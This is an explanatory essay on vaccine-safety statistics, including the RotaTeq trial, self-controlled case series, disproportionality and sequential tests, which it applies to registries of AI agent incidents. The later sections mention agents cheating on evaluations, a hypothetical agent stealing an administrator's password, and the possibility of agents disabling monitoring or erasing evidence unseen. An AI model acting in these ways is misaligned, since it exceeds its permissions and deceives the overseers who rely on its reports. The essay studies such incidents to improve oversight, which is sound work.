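Intussusception also occurs in unvaccinated infants, so a trial of a new vaccine needed a large placebo group and could not just aim for zero cases and apply the rule of three. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain how Merck planned the trial of its vaccine RotaTeq. With 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, they expected about eight cases during the periods of interest if the vaccine was harmless. For the trial to succeed, the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or below. With eight cases, that meant at most four in the vaccine group. If the result did not meet this criterion, the trial would add 10,000 infants at a time, up to a total of 100,000.

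A safety board also checked the totals after every confirmed case and could stop the trial if the lower end of the interval rose above 1. In simulations, this rule stopped 6% of trials of a harmless vaccine and 85% to 91% of trials of a vaccine like RotaShield.

Merck enrolled more infants in its trial because results from the first 60,000 did not meet the success criterion. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that 12 of 34,035 vaccinated infants and 15 of 34,003 on placebo had an intussusception within a year. The US Sentinel Initiative gives a relative risk of 1.6 (0.4 to 6.4) for the 42 days after any dose. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reports that a trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants also found no increase in intussusception.

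Both vaccines were later found to carry a small risk of intussusception. NEJM Journal Watch puts it at one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, based on monitoring in several countries. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* estimates about 1.5 per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq. At that rate, we would expect about half an extra case among the 34,035 vaccinated infants in the trial. The trials were large enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not one several times smaller.

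### The self-controlled case series

CDC's investigators also used the self-controlled case series, a method that needs data only on affected children. It compares the period after vaccination, when the vaccine might cause harm, with the rest of the same child's time under observation. Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures*, give the likelihood for a child observed from time a to time b. If λ(t) is the child's event rate at time t, the probability density of an event at t, given that one occurred, is

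λ(t) / ∫ₐᵇ λ(s) ds.

Suppose the rate is ρ times as high during r risk days as during the other u days. The event then falls in the risk period with probability

ρr / (ρr + u).

Each child's underlying rate cancels out, so permanent differences between children can't bias the result. The analyst doesn't need to know how many children had no event, because they contribute nothing to the result.

Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, work through ten cases of viral meningitis in one-year-olds. The suspected cause was a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with a risk period from day 15 to day 35. One child had no risk period during the year. Leaving age aside, the other nine give a simple estimate:

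1. Each child had 21 risk days and 344 other days.
2. Five of the nine events fell in the risk period, so the most likely ρ satisfies 21ρ/(21ρ + 344) = 5/9.
3. Solving gives ρ = (5/4) × (344/21) ≈ 20, with an exact 95% interval of 4.4 to 103.

Meningitis was more common in the first half of the year, which also contained all nine risk periods, so part of this ratio reflects age. Whitaker and colleagues allow the meningitis rate to differ between the two halves and get a ratio of 12.

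For an agent, the exposure could be a failed command. Suppose 20 runs with incidents each have 100 steps and one failed command, and in eight of them the first incident comes in the ten steps after the failure. The estimated incident rate in those ten steps is (8/12) × (90/10) = 6 times the rate in the rest of the run. A difficult task or a bad prompt that affects the whole run equally cannot explain this ratio. The analyst would still have to adjust for step number, as Whitaker and colleagues did for age, because both failures and incidents may become more common late in a run.

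The method assumes that events recur independently or are rare. In *Self-controlled case series methods*, Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker (2016) consider it valid for events that can happen only once if at most 10% of the whole population has one during the study. If one event makes another more likely, they recommend analysing only the first. In *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026) allow the first event of each episode if the episodes are independent. An analysis of first incidents in Mythos 5's runs would fail the 10% criterion because 21% of those runs had an incident.

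Events must also not change later exposure. Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie and colleagues studied 2,894 strokes in France and found that people delayed or skipped COVID-19 vaccination after a stroke. This left few strokes just before vaccination, which made the period afterwards look dangerous by comparison. The standard method gave a ratio significantly above 1, but the ratio fell significantly below 1 when they treated all the time before vaccination as a separate period. Their modified method disregards exposures after the event. The same problem can arise with agents, for example if an agent stops getting failed commands after it steals an administrator's password.

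### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality measures need even less information. They compare the share of a product's reports that mention an event with the same share for all other products. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Bowel obstruction | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for the vaccine | a = 10 | b = 190 |
| Reports for all other products | c = 500 | d = 99,500 |

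The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a + b)]/[c/(c + d)] = 5%/0.5% = 10. The reporting odds ratio, ad/(bc), is 10.5. Neither is a ratio of risks, because the table leaves out everyone who took a product and had no adverse event. News coverage could produce a ratio of 10 for a harmless vaccine if it led doctors to report bowel obstructions and little else. The ratio could also be 1 for a dangerous vaccine that caused every kind of event equally often.

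Small counts produce extreme ratios. Suppose another product has only two reports, one of which mentions bowel obstruction. The expected count, E, is the product's number of reports times the event's share of all reports, or about 0.01. The observed count is 100 times as high, on the strength of one patient. A common remedy is to shrink the ratio towards 1 by adding a half to both counts:

(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5).

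This gives 2.9 for the single report, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 9.2, and 6.9 (3.4 to 11.7) for the ten reports in the table. Analysts usually flag a product-event pair only if the lower end of the interval is above 1, so they would flag the ten reports but not the single one.

### Searching many event types and looking repeatedly

An analyst who searches thousands of event types will find some high counts by chance. Likelihood ratio tests allow for this. For a product with R reports in total, the statistic for an event type with a reports is

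LR = (a/E)^a · ((R − a)/(R − E))^(R − a).

The analyst takes the largest value across all event types with a > E and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. Suppose 50 reports fall on 100 equally common event types, and one type has five. If every type is possible, the probability that any type reaches five is about 1.5%, so the analyst would flag that type. A zero-inflated version allows for structural zeros, which are event types that cannot occur, such as pregnancy complications with a drug that only men take. If 60 of the 100 types are impossible, the same 50 reports fall on only 40 types. The probability that any type reaches five is then about 28%, so the analyst would no longer flag the type with five reports.

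Reports also accumulate over time, and someone who tests them every week at the 5% level will eventually raise a false alarm. Sequential tests set a higher threshold so that the chance of a false alarm stays at 5% over the whole monitoring period. One widely used version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, calculates

c · ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

whenever the number of events so far, c, exceeds the expected number, μ. If monitoring continues until ten events are expected, the threshold is about 3.5. Four events when one is expected would be significant in a single test (p = 0.019), but the statistic is only 2.5, so monitoring continues. A fifth event at that point would raise it to 4.0 and trigger the alarm.

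### Duplicates, faulty batches and repeat events

All these methods treat reports, or at least patients, as independent. The next table shows what happens when they are not.

| Method | Duplicate reports | One faulty batch | Several events in one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality with shrinkage | Two extra copies of the single report raise its ratio from 2.9 to 6.7 and the lower end to 1.6, above the usual limit | The ratio rises for the whole product | Separate reports of each event act like duplicates |
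| Likelihood ratio test, with or without zero-inflation | The largest count may be largest because of copies | Related event types rise together | One report that lists five symptoms adds to five counts, so the counts are not independent |
| Sequential test | One copy can turn four events into five and trigger the alarm | Events arrive in groups, which causes more false alarms | Same effect as a batch |
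| Self-controlled case series | The same timing counts twice | The ratio may apply only to people who received that batch | Recording one child's meningitis five times changes 5 of 9 to 9 of 13, and ρ from 20 to 37 |

Shrinkage corrects for chance variation in small counts, not for duplicate reports. Database staff look for duplicates by comparing reports on age, sex, place, dates, product and event. CDC also telephoned doctors or parents about the RotaShield reports, and X-ray examinations confirmed all 15 cases. No two cases have the same combination of state, age, sex, dose number and time to onset. In the RotaTeq trial, a committee that did not know who had received the vaccine confirmed each case before the safety board counted it.

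Investigators check for a faulty batch by comparing batch numbers and repeating the analysis without the suspect batch. The RotaShield cases came from seven states over seven months, so a single bad batch is an unlikely explanation. When a patient has repeat events, analysts usually count that patient once per type of event, as in trials.

A faulty batch of one product can also hide a problem with another. If a faulty batch of some other product added 1,000 reports of bowel obstruction to the invented table, the vaccine's proportional reporting ratio would fall from 10 to 3.4, even though neither the vaccine nor its own reports had changed.

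### What lists of agent incidents can signal

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of sources and merged duplicates to get 487 records. Its rules count a whole campaign as one record, however many victims or malicious files it involved. The AI Incident Database similarly appears to list 34 reports under one incident, a spying campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent. Merging prevents publicity from inflating the count, but it also hides clustering. Under a rule like this, AISI's exercise, which involved 19 incidents in ten runs, could become a single record.

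Merged records can still depend on each other. A generative AI agent took the action in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm rather than a demonstration. The 95% interval is 20% to 29% if the records are independent, but 15% to 38% when Kumar and colleagues resample whole source websites. The 336 records therefore give about as much information about this share as 50 independent records would. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the records, none with real harm, and excluding that website raises the share to 31%.

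Disproportionality can mislead here as well. Real harm appears in 54% of records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants, a ratio of more than six. This ratio reflects how people discovered the problems more than how dangerous the agents are, because most records on assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed before anyone was hurt. Among records of attacks in the wild and of failures without an attacker, real harm occurred in 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents and 6 of 7 for assistants.

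METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, so comparing developers by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more. In none of the 44 cases did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence. An agent that succeeded in doing so would probably not be on the list, so the upper bound of about 7% that the rule of three gives for zero cases in 44 would be meaningless. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

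These lists can show that a type of failure exists, as VAERS did for intussusception. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that InjecAgent, a well-known security test with 1,054 cases, includes only attacks. An evaluator can therefore add tests without an attacker, even though the registry gives no rate for these failures.

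### From a list to a rate

CDC could calculate an expected number of cases because it knew roughly how many doses doctors had given. The equivalent for agents is the number of runs. Suppose a registry lists ten affected runs of one model version, and the developer discloses that this version completed two million runs in the same period. The rate is then at least one in 200,000, and one in 100,000 if half of all affected runs go unreported. To make such a calculation possible, developers would need to release:

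- the number of runs for each model version and month, including clean runs, and how many of them a monitor checked;
- the number of affected runs behind each public report, with a run identifier so that registries can recognise two reports of the same run;
- the version of the prompt, tools and test environment for each affected run, which serve the purpose of a batch number, and the total number of runs for each version;
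- the step of every incident and of relevant events such as failed commands, for a self-controlled analysis.

Developers may be unwilling to release millions of clean runs, but a random sample would be enough for many purposes. CDC's study of RotaShield used about four unaffected infants for each affected one. A developer could similarly release all affected runs and four random clean runs for each, with private details removed. Outside researchers could then compare how often the runs in each group had internet access or a particular prompt. If the developer also stated the total number of runs, the researchers could estimate the incident rate under each condition.
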